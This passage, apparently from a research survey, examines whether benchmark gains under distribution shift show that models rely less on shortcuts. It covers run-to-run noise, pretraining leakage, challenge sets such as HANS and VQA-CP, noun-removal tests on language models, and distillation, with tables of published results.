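If the scores are normally distributed, the averages will differ by more than 15 points in about a third of comparisons and by more than 30 points in one in 20. Researchers must also estimate the spread from the same few runs, so with three runs of each method, a standard significance test at the 5% level would require a difference of about 43 points.

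On these pairs, the product of experts averaged 54.3%, JTT 34.2% and ERM 9.5%. Given the spread of each method's scores, the product of experts' lead over ERM is just large enough to pass such a test, but its 20-point lead over JTT is not. Its lead over JTT on HANS as a whole is also too small, at 5.6 points when the test would require about eight.

At a standard deviation of 18.9 points, researchers would need about 110 runs of each method before a five-point difference reached the 5% threshold. Reporting only the best run inflates the score further, because the best of ten runs would be about 29 points above the method's true average.

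The random seed can also affect whether a method works at all. When Ravuru and Srivastava followed the published recipe for last-layer retraining, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% with the three seeds. RoBERTa's stayed between 87.3% and 87.6%, so testing the recipe only on RoBERTa would not have revealed the problem. Ravuru and Srivastava used a more stable form of regularisation in their main experiments.

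### Leakage through pretraining

Most image classifiers in these studies are pretrained on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. If the hidden domain also consists of photographs, the classifier has already learned from similar images, often of the same kinds of object.

Yu and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing training the whole network with training only the last layer, so that the features come entirely from pretraining. Office-Home, in the last two rows, has 65 classes of everyday objects in four styles.

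| Hidden domain | Pretraining | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | ImageNet with labels | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | ImageNet with labels | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home, average | ImageNet with labels | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| Office-Home, average | Images without labels | 43.4% | 57.3% |

On PACS photographs and on Office-Home, training only the last layer worked at least as well as training the whole network. Yu and colleagues conclude that these scores come mostly from pretraining and are weak evidence of what the model learned from the training domains. The pattern disappeared on sketches, which look least like ImageNet images, and also when pretraining used no labels.

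Another possible explanation for part of the result is that training the whole network damages good pretrained features. Training only the last layer could then do better even if ImageNet did not closely match the test images. In either case, a new training method may score higher on such a benchmark because it preserves the pretrained features better. That would be useful to a developer, but it would not show that the method keeps a model from relying on a spurious correlation in the training data.

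The methods' rankings changed when Yu and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels instead of one pretrained with them, and held out more than one domain at a time in datasets that had enough domains. Fishr fell from third place to eighth, and RSC rose from seventh to second. Some of this movement is probably noise, since the methods ranked fifth to ninth were within 0.7 points of each other. Fishr's old scores also came from the paper that introduced it, while Yu and colleagues produced the new ones themselves.

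Test data can also leak through tuning. In one experiment on NICO++, a dataset of objects photographed in six conditions, Yu and colleagues chose the settings that did best on a single hidden domain. Accuracy was 1.26 points higher than when they chose settings using in-distribution data. When they chose one group of settings for three hidden domains, the advantage fell to 0.72 points, which is still at least as large as many published gains.

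### What a paper has to report

A higher score counts as a gain on an unknown shift only if no information about that shift entered training, tuning or selection, and if chance is an unlikely explanation. Readers can check this if a paper reports:

- *The selection rule for every method, including ERM.* This covers the validation data, the metric, the number of settings and the choice of stopping epoch. It also covers how the researchers chose the range of settings to search, because they can narrow that range after seeing test results.
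- *A result without group labels at any stage.* The validation set should have the same imbalance as the training set.
- *The score of every run, with the number of runs fixed in advance.* If scores vary by four points between runs, a three-point gain reaches the 5% threshold only with about 14 runs of each method.
- *The pretraining data, and the accuracy with only the last layer trained.* A method should beat this baseline before its researchers credit the gain to what it learned from the training domains.
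- *Results on several test shifts with the same settings for all of them.* These should include the shifts on which the method did not help.

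## Does a higher score under shift mean that the model relies less on shortcuts?

When a new method raises accuracy on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, researchers often conclude that the model has stopped using a shortcut. The score alone does not support that conclusion. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer on a share q of a test set. If the model's accuracy is a on those examples and b on the others, its overall accuracy is

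q · a + (1 − q) · b

The gap a − b is a rough measure of how much the model relies on the shortcut. The table shows one model and four modified versions of it. The last two columns give each model's accuracy on a new dataset where the shortcut works 80% of the time, and on a challenge set where it never works.

| Model | a | b | Gap | New dataset | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 50% | 40 | 82.0% | 50% |
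| Relies less on the shortcut | 88% | 70% | 18 | 84.4% | 70% |
| Relies more on the shortcut | 95% | 40% | 55 | 84.0% | 40% |
| Has learned the opposite bias | 55% | 80% | −25 | 60.0% | 80% |
| Is better at everything | 94% | 54% | 40 | 86.0% | 54% |

Three of the four changes raise accuracy on the new dataset, but the one that raises it most leaves the gap unchanged. The model with the highest score on the challenge set does badly on examples where the shortcut gives the right answer.

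### The new dataset may contain the same shortcut

Datasets for the same task often come from similar sources, and their makers often give annotators similar instructions. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, studied the consequences in question answering, where a model reads a passage and marks the words that answer a question. They compared ten models trained on a dataset called SQuAD, including five of the most downloaded public ones. They ranked the models by accuracy on five OOD datasets, and again by reliance on five shortcuts that earlier researchers had documented:

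- choosing an answer close to words from the question
- choosing an answer that contains words from the question
- choosing an answer that shares rare keywords with the question
- choosing the first name of the right type, such as a person for a "who" question
- choosing an answer of a typical length

They measured reliance with a procedure introduced in *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023). They split SQuAD's validation questions by whether a shortcut works and calculated the relative drop in accuracy on the questions where it does not.

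The table shows how closely the accuracy ranking on each dataset matched the ranking by average reliance. Agreement is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The last column gives the average reliance of a RoBERTa-large model trained on that dataset.

| Dataset | Rank agreement | Most accurate model | Reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | DeBERTa-large | 15.3% |
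| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | DeBERTa-large | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | T5-large | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | DeBERTa-large and ELECTRA-large | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | ELECTRA-large | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | T5-large | 3.2% |

An agreement of 0.70 means that the two rankings put about 85% of pairs of models in the same order. At 0.09 the share is about 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A developer looking for the model least reliant on shortcuts would therefore have done better using ordinary in-distribution (ID) accuracy than NaturalQuestions or SearchQA. With ten models, reversing one pair changes the agreement by about 0.04, so the other three OOD datasets did better than ID accuracy by only one to three pairs.

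ELECTRA-large relied least on the shortcuts, but Štefánik and colleagues report that a different model scored best on three of the five OOD datasets. On a fourth, TriviaQA, DeBERTa-large also scored higher than ELECTRA-large, but by less than 0.1 points. Someone choosing a model by its score on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions would have picked T5-large, which has an average drop of 4.65% where a shortcut fails, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA-large. The paper gives this as a 23% larger dependence, but the difference calculated from these figures is 29%.

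Part of that difference may not come from shortcuts. Answer length accounts for between 42% and 65% of each model's average drop. Mikula and colleagues found that people also do worse on questions with long answers, because it is harder to say where a long answer begins and ends. Without answer length, T5-large would have the third-lowest reliance of the ten models.

The last column of the table helps to explain why OOD accuracy can miss a shortcut. Every model was tested for the same SQuAD shortcuts, and those trained on other datasets still relied on them. The drop was about five times as large after training on TriviaQA or SearchQA as after training on SQuAD. Some of this increase may come from the measure, because the same absolute drop is a larger relative drop for a model that is less accurate on SQuAD overall. The column also shows that a good test set can be bad training data. Accuracy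 on TriviaQA agreed best with the shortcut ranking, but training on TriviaQA produced one of the two models that relied most on the shortcuts.

Mikula and colleagues found that a debiasing method can raise OOD scores while increasing reliance on the shortcut it targets. They trained BERT with confidence regularisation to stop it from choosing answers close to the question's words. Its F1 score on NaturalQuestions rose by 7.5 points and its average over three OOD datasets rose by 2.8, but its measured reliance on that shortcut also rose by 1.1 points. A variant of product of experts reduced reliance the most on average but lowered OOD scores by an average of 5.3 points.

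These agreement figures apply to question answering. Štefánik and colleagues could not repeat the study in natural language inference (NLI), where they knew of only three documented shortcuts. But the same mechanism can operate in classification. For example, the hypotheses in both SNLI and MultiNLI contain cues to the label, so a model trained on MultiNLI that improves on SNLI may still rely on those cues as much as before.

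### A challenge set can reward the opposite bias

When a shortcut gives the wrong answer throughout a test set, a model can score well by doing the reverse of what the shortcut suggests. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found an extreme case in VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about pictures. Its makers arranged the data so that, among questions with the same opening words, answers common in training were rare in the test set.

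Researchers wrote a program that ignored the pictures and answered at random, giving answers that were rare in training often and common ones rarely. On the yes-or-no questions in the VQA-CP test set, it scored 83.3%, compared with 43.0% for an ordinary trained model and 72.8% for the best published method they listed. On questions held back from the training data, the program scored 55.4% and the ordinary model 79.5%. Most researchers using VQA-CP had also selected models on its test set, so their tuning could favour models that reverse the training frequencies, even if nobody intended it.

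HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, includes pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, so a model that has learned the opposite bias loses points on them. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) report separate scores for the pairs where the shortcut works and the pairs where it fails, using BERT models trained on MultiNLI. One method they test continues training on "forgettable" examples, which a simple model never learned or learned and later got wrong. Another is a product of experts with TinyBERT as the biased model.

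| Method | MultiNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | HANS overall | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2% | 98.5% | 29.3% | 63.9% | 1.63 |
| Forgettable examples | 82.7% | 91.8% | 55.9% | 73.8% | 1.54 |
| Product of experts | 80.0% | 71.6% | 62.2% | 66.9% | 0.88 |

The last column uses the accuracies on the two halves to estimate how well each model separates entailed from non-entailed pairs. Assume that a model gives each pair an entailment score and answers "entailment" when the score exceeds a threshold, and that the scores of the two kinds of pair follow normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is then the sum of the probits of the two accuracies. By this measure, neither method made BERT better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, and the product of experts made it worse. Changing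 only the threshold of the ordinary model would have raised its overall score to about 79%.

The calculation is rough because HANS combines sentence types on which BERT behaves very differently, but it shows that more frequent "non-entailment" answers could produce the whole gain, including the rise in the overall score. On WANLI, a dataset of generated NLI pairs, the product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 56.9% to 71.6%. This is some evidence against that explanation, although one overall score cannot rule out a change in how often the model gives each answer.

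Rajaee and colleagues also found a bias that HANS cannot detect. They grouped SNLI pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise and tested the ordinary BERT model on each group.

| Word overlap | Accuracy on entailment | Accuracy on non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 40% to 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| Above 0% and below 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
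| None | 61.6% | 95.2% |

With complete word overlap, BERT nearly always answers "entailment". With little overlap, it tends to answer "non-entailment", a tendency called the reverse word-overlap bias. Ordinary training already produced this bias, and none of the three debiasing methods tested reduced it noticeably. The methods improved accuracy on non-entailed pairs mainly where overlap was complete or nearly complete, which is the condition that HANS tests.

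Some of the gap at low overlap probably arises because some pairs are harder than others. To recognize that "People are outside" follows from "A couple sits in the grass", a model has to connect "couple" with "people" and "grass" with "outside", while many unrelated sentences are easy to reject. Even so, a model can improve on HANS and still use the amount of overlap as a cue in most other pairs.

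### Biased information can survive a change in predictions

A model's answers can become less biased while its internal representation still carries the biased feature. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) tests for this with a probe, a small linear classifier that receives only BERT's representation of a sentence pair. In one test, the probe had to decide whether the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise. The paper measures how many times shorter a message listing the correct answers becomes with the probe's help, so a higher number means the feature is easier to read from the representation.

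Ordinary BERT trained on MultiNLI scored 6.5% on the HANS pairs where this shortcut fails, and its bias had a readability score of 3.2. The debiased model that did best on those pairs, at 57.6%, had a higher readability score of 4.7. Across datasets and biases, models with larger gains on challenge sets also tended to have more readable biases in six of seven comparisons, though each comparison covered only six to eight models. Making one debiasing method stronger also made the bias easier to read.

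A debiased model may need to represent word overlap to discount it, so the increase does not prove that the model uses the feature. Mendelson and Belinkov say that the increase is not necessarily bad. But improvement on a challenge set does not show that training has removed the feature, and retraining the last layer on data with the original correlation could bring the shortcut back.

A model can also shift its reliance to another cue, as in the Whac-a-Mole effect. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six tasks with two planted cues and identified only one to the debiasing method. The table shows how often BERT's answer matched the one a cue suggested, before and after debiasing with a product of experts. A value of 0.5 means the cue has no influence.

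| Task | Known cue | Hidden cue | Accuracy without either cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two numbers is greater | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 0.90 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6% → 70.1% |
| Resolve pronouns using common sense | 0.92 → 0.48 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2% → 50.6% |

A test of the known cue alone would have shown complete success on all three tasks. On the pronoun task, however, the model had switched entirely to the hidden cue and still performed at chance when neither cue was present. Reliance on the hidden cue rose in all six tasks with a product of experts and with reweighting, but in only three with confidence regularisation. The tasks are small and largely artificial, with at most two cues each, so they do not show how common such switches are in ordinary datasets.

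In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tried to weaken thousands of correlations in real data at once. In SNLI's training data, for example, 2,368 pairs containing "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. They weighted the training examples so that each of 3,866 words would occur about equally often with every label. The average deviation from equal shares fell from 0.057 to 0.040 on SNLI and from 0.154 to 0.047 on Quora Question Pairs (QQP).

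They then trained RoBERTa-large on the weighted data and tested it on examples containing the words most strongly linked to each label. If the model had not learned these links, it should have been equally accurate whether an example had the usual label for its word or a different one. It was still more accurate on examples with the usual label. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below 10⁻¹³ in every SNLI run and at most about 1 in 80,000 in every QQP run. Some bias therefore remained, but these probabilities do not measure its size.

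Pretraining cannot be the only cause, because networks trained from scratch on the weighted data showed the same bias. Serrano and colleagues found that balancing single words had made the labels of adjacent word pairs less balanced, with the average deviation in SNLI rising from 0.059 to 0.122. This may explain the bias, because a model could recover much of the old correlation from these slightly more complex features. Another possibility is that the examples with unusual labels were too few and too similar for the model to learn from, however much weight they received.

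### Does a gain on one shift carry over to another?

A method that teaches a model the task itself should improve accuracy under many kinds of shift. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tests this in NLI with two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, fine-tuned on 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI. It tracks accuracy on seven OOD tests during training and measures how the results on different tests correlate after controlling for ID accuracy.

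The correlations between test scores followed no consistent pattern. Scores on two tests could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and the correlations were no stronger in larger models. Which model scored higher also depended on the test. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 76.8% on SciTail, a set of science questions, compared with 60.7% for the largest OLMo2 model. On PAWS, where guessing gives 50%, OPT scored 49.7% and OLMo2 69.6%.

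Gains can also fail to carry over when the examples within a group change between training and testing. On CelebA, the worst group is usually blond men. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) changed this group so that none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses and all of those in the test set did. It made a similar change to Waterbirds, where the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. All the methods in the table had group labels.

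| Method | CelebA, original | CelebA, changed group | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive data expansion (PDE) | 91.0% | 56.3% | 90.3% | 84.4% |
| Worst-group training | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.7% | 50.3% | 90.2% | 89.2% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4% | 72.1% | 90.8% | 93.7% |

PDE starts with a balanced set of groups and adds data in stages. It had the best worst-group accuracy on the original CelebA, but that accuracy fell by 34.7 points when the group's make-up changed. PDE's scores after the change varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points over three runs, but every other method also lost at least 18 points. PDE's average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, so someone looking only at the average would have missed the failure.

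The apparent gains on the changed Waterbirds come from wrong labels in the original dataset. After Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, worst-group training scored 94.1% on the original group and 91.7% on the changed group.

Removing blond men with glasses from the CelebA training set made glasses a perfect sign of dark hair among men. This added a correlation that the group labels did not describe, so the drop on CelebA doesn't show that the methods had failed to deal with gender. Jo and colleagues' method reduced the drop but still lost 18.3 points. It trains the network on small worst-case changes to its internal representation of each group, with larger changes for smaller groups.

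### Measuring reliance more directly

Paired edits, which UNMASK and PEEL use to find shortcuts, also directly measure how much a model relies on them. Each pair is two versions of the same input, so a change in the output cannot come from one set of examples being harder than another.

The kind of edit affects what the test measures. A cue-conflict test might combine the shape of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant and record which animal the model names. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that this shows which cue the model follows when the two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppresses one cue at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. Its results suggest that convolutional networks rely strongly on local shape, which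 challenges the common view that they rely mainly on texture.

These measures can give very different results, as the two-feature example shows. Its best ID predictor follows the spurious feature S whenever S conflicts with the core feature C. But in a suppression test that sets S to zero, the predictor follows C, and accuracy falls only from 95% to 80%. The conflict test alone would suggest that the model ignores C, even though it can still use C when S is removed.

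A split test needs no edits. An evaluator who suspects a shortcut divides existing test examples by whether it gives the right answer, and reports accuracy on both parts, as in the first table of this section. The size of the gap needs care, for reasons that Mikula and colleagues set out:

- *The gap can shrink without any improvement.* If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% where the shortcut works and stays at 50% elsewhere, the gap halves although the model has only become worse. The evaluator should therefore check that accuracy has risen where the shortcut fails.
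- *One part may be harder for everyone.* People's accuracy on the same two parts gives an estimate of the gap that difficulty alone would produce.
- *Chance can create a gap.* Mikula and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 800 examples from each part, and compared a low estimate for the better part with a high estimate for the worse one. Their figures are therefore cautious estimates of the true gap.

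Ravuru and Srivastava use a related check to screen text patterns before they make edits. They take examples where a pattern is present but its usual label is wrong, and test whether the classifier predicts that label more often than when the pattern is absent.

Edits and splits require a named feature, so they cannot directly measure reliance on a correlation that nobody has identified. To look for such reliance, an evaluator can test the same trained model on several different kinds of shift, such as a new source, a later period and a set of minimally revised examples. Teney, Kafle and colleagues recommend varying both the type and the strength of the shift, and scoring the same model on in-distribution data without retraining it. A model that has learned the opposite of one shortcut should lose accuracy on the tests where that shortcut still works. This approach would miss a shortcut that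 works in all of the test sets.

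## Has large-scale pretraining solved the problem?

Many of the models described so far learned their task from one labelled dataset, along with that dataset's spurious correlations. Large language models and vision-language models are instead pretrained on much of the public web and can often do a task without further training. A model that was never trained on MultiNLI (MNLI) cannot have learned from it that "never" suggests a contradiction. Its pretraining data also cover so many sources and styles that switching from product reviews to tweets may not present it with unfamiliar text.

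### Evidence that pretraining helps

An early study, *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020), compared 13 text models, from simple word counting to BERT and RoBERTa, on seven datasets. When rating how similar two captions are, an LSTM, an older type of network, scored over 35% lower on captions from a new source, while RoBERTa scored slightly higher. BERT trained on MNLI's telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

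Larger versions of BERT lost at least as much accuracy under shift as smaller ones. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more data than BERT Large, was more robust. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because models using GloVe, an older set of word representations, were less robust than BERT even though GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and BERT on about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety of the data and the pretraining task may also matter.

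The MNLI shifts were mild, however. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for every genre, so a cue such as negation probably predicts the label as well for letters as for telephone conversations.

Newer models also score higher than RoBERTa on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a much harder test. RoBERTa averaged about 56% on ANLI's three rounds after training on them. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports 75.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and 71.4% for GPT-4o, neither of which was trained on the task. People wrote ANLI's examples to fool BERT and RoBERTa, which may account for part of the newer models' lead.

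Small language models have improved too. In 2023, Mistral-7B scored below 70% on standard NLI tests when Gupta and colleagues gave it a few examples in its prompt. In 2026, OLMo 3 7B, a model of about the same size, scored 88.8% on MNLI without any examples.

### What counts as out-of-distribution for a model trained on the web?

Kannangara and Dutta define out-of-distribution data as data from a different distribution than the data used in any stage of training before deployment. Evaluators cannot check whether a test set meets this definition when a model's pretraining data are secret.

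If the pretraining data contain the test items, which is called contamination, the model may recall the answers. If the data contain only similar material, the model's ability may be real, but the test no longer shows how the model performs on unfamiliar inputs.

The labels "ID" and "OOD" can also lose their usual meaning when a model has not trained on the benchmark's own data. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports zero-shot results on 24 visual tasks, such as counting points and folding shapes. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the ID part and 80.6% on the OOD part, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. These drops may only mean that the OOD part is harder. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty interpreting vision-language models' scores on their OODSelect subsets.

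### Testing models with the nouns removed

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for shortcuts by removing information that a reader needs. For example, removing the nouns from "The committee did not approve the budget" leaves "The did not approve the". In earlier work, people had found many sentence pairs altered this way difficult or impossible to label. A model that still predicts the right label may have memorized the original pair, or may be using a remaining cue such as "not".

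They tested eight large language models and several smaller fine-tuned ones, including RoBERTa. To compare systems with different starting accuracies, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

R = 100 · (score on altered text − chance) / (score on original text − chance)

RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MNLI and 72.8% without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so it kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, which gives an R of 72%.

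| System | MNLI accuracy | MNLI, R without nouns | ANLI accuracy | ANLI, R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
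| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

The systems that answer directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference to the share kept, which was similar for OLMo 3 7B and 32B on both datasets, even though the 32B model was ten points more accurate on ANLI.

Shuffling the words had a similar effect. The six language models whose answer scores were available kept 32% to 52% on MNLI and 2% to 26% on ANLI.

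Altered text also pushes language models towards a single answer. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52%. This lowers accuracy even if the model can still tell the items apart. The researchers corrected for it by subtracting each answer's average score over all the items before choosing the highest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% on MNLI with this correction and would have kept only 22% without it. Mistral Large 3 provides no answer scores, so they could not correct its result, which is the lowest in the MNLI column.

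### Memorised items or surviving cues?

MNLI is old and widely copied, so contamination could explain why models do better on it without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for MNLI texts in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of the OLMo models they tested. They counted a text as present if the data contained any 13 consecutive words from it.

The pretraining data contained 21% of MNLI's premises but over 70% of those in ANLI's first two rounds, which come mostly from Wikipedia. If seeing the premises during pretraining made models robust, they should have kept more of their performance on those rounds than on MNLI. The long hypotheses in both datasets are specific to the benchmarks and rarely appeared in the pretraining data.

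The researchers also compared items whose premises were found in the training data with the rest. Of 80 comparisons across models, datasets and kinds of alteration, seven showed a difference significant at the 5% level, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. The average difference was under one point. This is evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but the search would have missed reworded copies, and the training data of most of the other models are not public.

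The other possible explanation is that cues in the hypothesis keep accuracy up. If so, models should lose less accuracy on the items that a classifier can get right from the hypothesis alone. A word-counting classifier trained only on the hypotheses, to test this, got 54.3% of MNLI right and 42% to 43% of each ANLI round.

The OLMo models and Qwen3.8-27B showed this pattern on MNLI. With nouns removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the items with usable cues than on the others. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes words such as "not" and "never", and in that test the three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the items with usable cues than on the others.

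The other models did not show the pattern consistently. When the nouns were missing, GPT-4o's score fell 9.2 points more on the items with usable cues than on the other items. GPT-4o may rely on cues that the simple classifier misses, such as word overlap. The researchers also could not rule out memorisation for models with undisclosed training data.

### Newly written items

The strongest evidence comes from 368 new items that none of the models could have seen, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the study wrote the hypotheses for 316 of them, following MNLI's instructions for 168 and avoiding its best-known cues for another 148. The remaining 52 items pair sentences from old and new versions of Wikipedia articles. Volunteers checked the labels.

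| Text that remains | R, MNLI-style items | R, items without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When the nouns were removed, each of the eight language models kept more of its score on the MNLI-style items than on the other items. When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested this way kept less on the MNLI-style items. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the items were new.

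The size of the effect is less certain. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the difference without nouns was only four points. Most items had a single annotator. The hypotheses without the cues were also longer, so the two sets differ in more than their cues.

The models scored 93% to 98% on items without the cues when the text was complete, so these results do not show that they need shortcuts to answer such questions. A model may be able to draw an inference and also guess from a cue when the inference is impossible. MNLI accuracy cannot separate the two abilities because both lead to the same answers.

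A model can also answer without the evidence by using knowledge of the subject. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested five models on yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, with the evidence passages removed. The models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance ranking performance, although a classifier trained on the wording of the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer. They attribute the models' remaining performance to biomedical knowledge.

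The same ambiguity affects other tests that change familiar words. *Caliper* (2026) replaced nouns to remove "lexical anchors" and reports that the scores of nine frontier models fell by an average of 29.6 points on CRASS, a test of counterfactual reasoning, and 18.0 points on e-CARE, a test of causal reasoning. The models may have relied on familiar wording, but knowing what the named things do is also part of reasoning about everyday causes.

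*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) links language models' accuracy on inferences about metaphors to word overlap and sentence length. In most cases, models did best on the original pairs, which share more words than the paraphrased pairs. The paraphrases may also be harder to understand, so this result does not prove that the models rely on word overlap.

### Does reasoning before answering remove the pattern?

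Grok 4.7, the only model in the noun study that reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, a much smaller gap than for the other systems. One would expect this if reasoning makes a model rely less on the cues in MNLI.

But Grok's MNLI figure is based on 400 items. Grok got about half of them right without nouns, which gives R a margin of error of roughly ±13 points. Grok also provides no answer scores, so the researchers could not correct for a preference for one answer. Such a preference more than halved DeepSeek-V4-Pro's uncorrected MNLI figure and could have lowered Grok's too.

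Grok followed the usual pattern on the new items, keeping 50% on the MNLI-style ones and 42% on those without the cues. A test of one model on so few items cannot show whether reasoning models in general avoid the shortcuts.

### Pretraining and the gains on image benchmarks

Methods for generalising to new image domains have improved greatly on the DomainBed suite since 2020, but many now start from CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked how much of the improvement comes from this pretraining.

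They used an open version of CLIP to measure how closely its representation of each test image matched that of the correct class name. They called images with a close match aligned and the rest misaligned. They excluded the images with the weakest matches, many of which were mislabeled, and those with the closest matches, which often contained the class name as text. They then trained every method from the same pretrained model and scored it on both groups.

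The table gives average accuracy over five datasets. CLIPood keeps the model's weights and outputs close to their pretrained values. MIRO + MPA keeps the model's internal features close to the pretrained ones and averages the model's weights over the course of training.

| Training | Aligned images | Misaligned images | Complete test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
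| Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| MIRO + MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Ordinary training (ERM) made the model worse than the pretrained model it started from. CLIPood beat the pretrained model by 5.7 points on aligned images, but nearly all of that gain came from the wildlife photographs in Terra Incognita. On the other four datasets, its average lead was less than half a point. Much of CLIPood's advantage over ERM on these images therefore comes from keeping what the model learned in pretraining.

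Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features and learn few new ones that generalise. Their results for misaligned images only partly support this. CLIPood beat the pretrained model by nine points on these images, so training on other domains helped, but it still scored almost 19 points below a model that had trained on the test domain.

The split also has a selection effect. Misaligned images are defined as those the pretrained model matches poorly to their class, so they are likely to be hard for any method built on that model. Even the model trained on the test domain scored 15 points lower on them. They also tended to show smaller objects, which could make them harder to classify even if a model used no shortcut.

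The researchers measured how similar each test image was to its closest match among 400 million pretraining images. This similarity predicted accuracy much less well than alignment did. As with the NLI premises, having similar material in the pretraining data is a poor guide to what a model can do with it.

### Do smaller models inherit robustness?

Developers often use distillation to make large models cheaper to run, training a small "student" to imitate a larger "teacher". Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2020 that a distilled version of BERT could be less robust than the original. Kannangara and Dutta report that the gap between teacher and student is larger on OOD data than on ID data. But their results tables list only students, so readers can't use them to compare each student's robustness with its teacher's.

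The table compares three ways of training distilled students on MNLI. The students come from two model families, DeBERTa-v3 and Qwen2.5. On HANS, the word-overlap test, guessing scores 50%.

| Student and test set | Standard distillation | With rewritten examples | Rewrites weighted by teacher consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, MNLI | 82.0% | 85.3% | 84.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3, HANS | 52.3% | 61.0% | 61.5% |
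| DeBERTa-v3, SNLI | 78.3% | 80.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5, MNLI | 81.9% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5, HANS | 51.7% | 52.8% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5, SNLI | 78.3% | 77.0% | 80.6% |

With standard distillation, both students scored about 82% on MNLI but close to 50% on HANS. The proposed method, in the last column, gives more weight to examples where rewording barely changes the teacher's answer. The reworded examples alone account for 2.6 points of its 4.3-point average gain on shifted data.

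The HANS gain is weak evidence about unidentified correlations, because the rewrites deliberately changed word overlap. Increasing the training data from 5,000 to 50,000 examples also raised the DeBERTa student's HANS score under the same method, from 52.0% to 68.2%.

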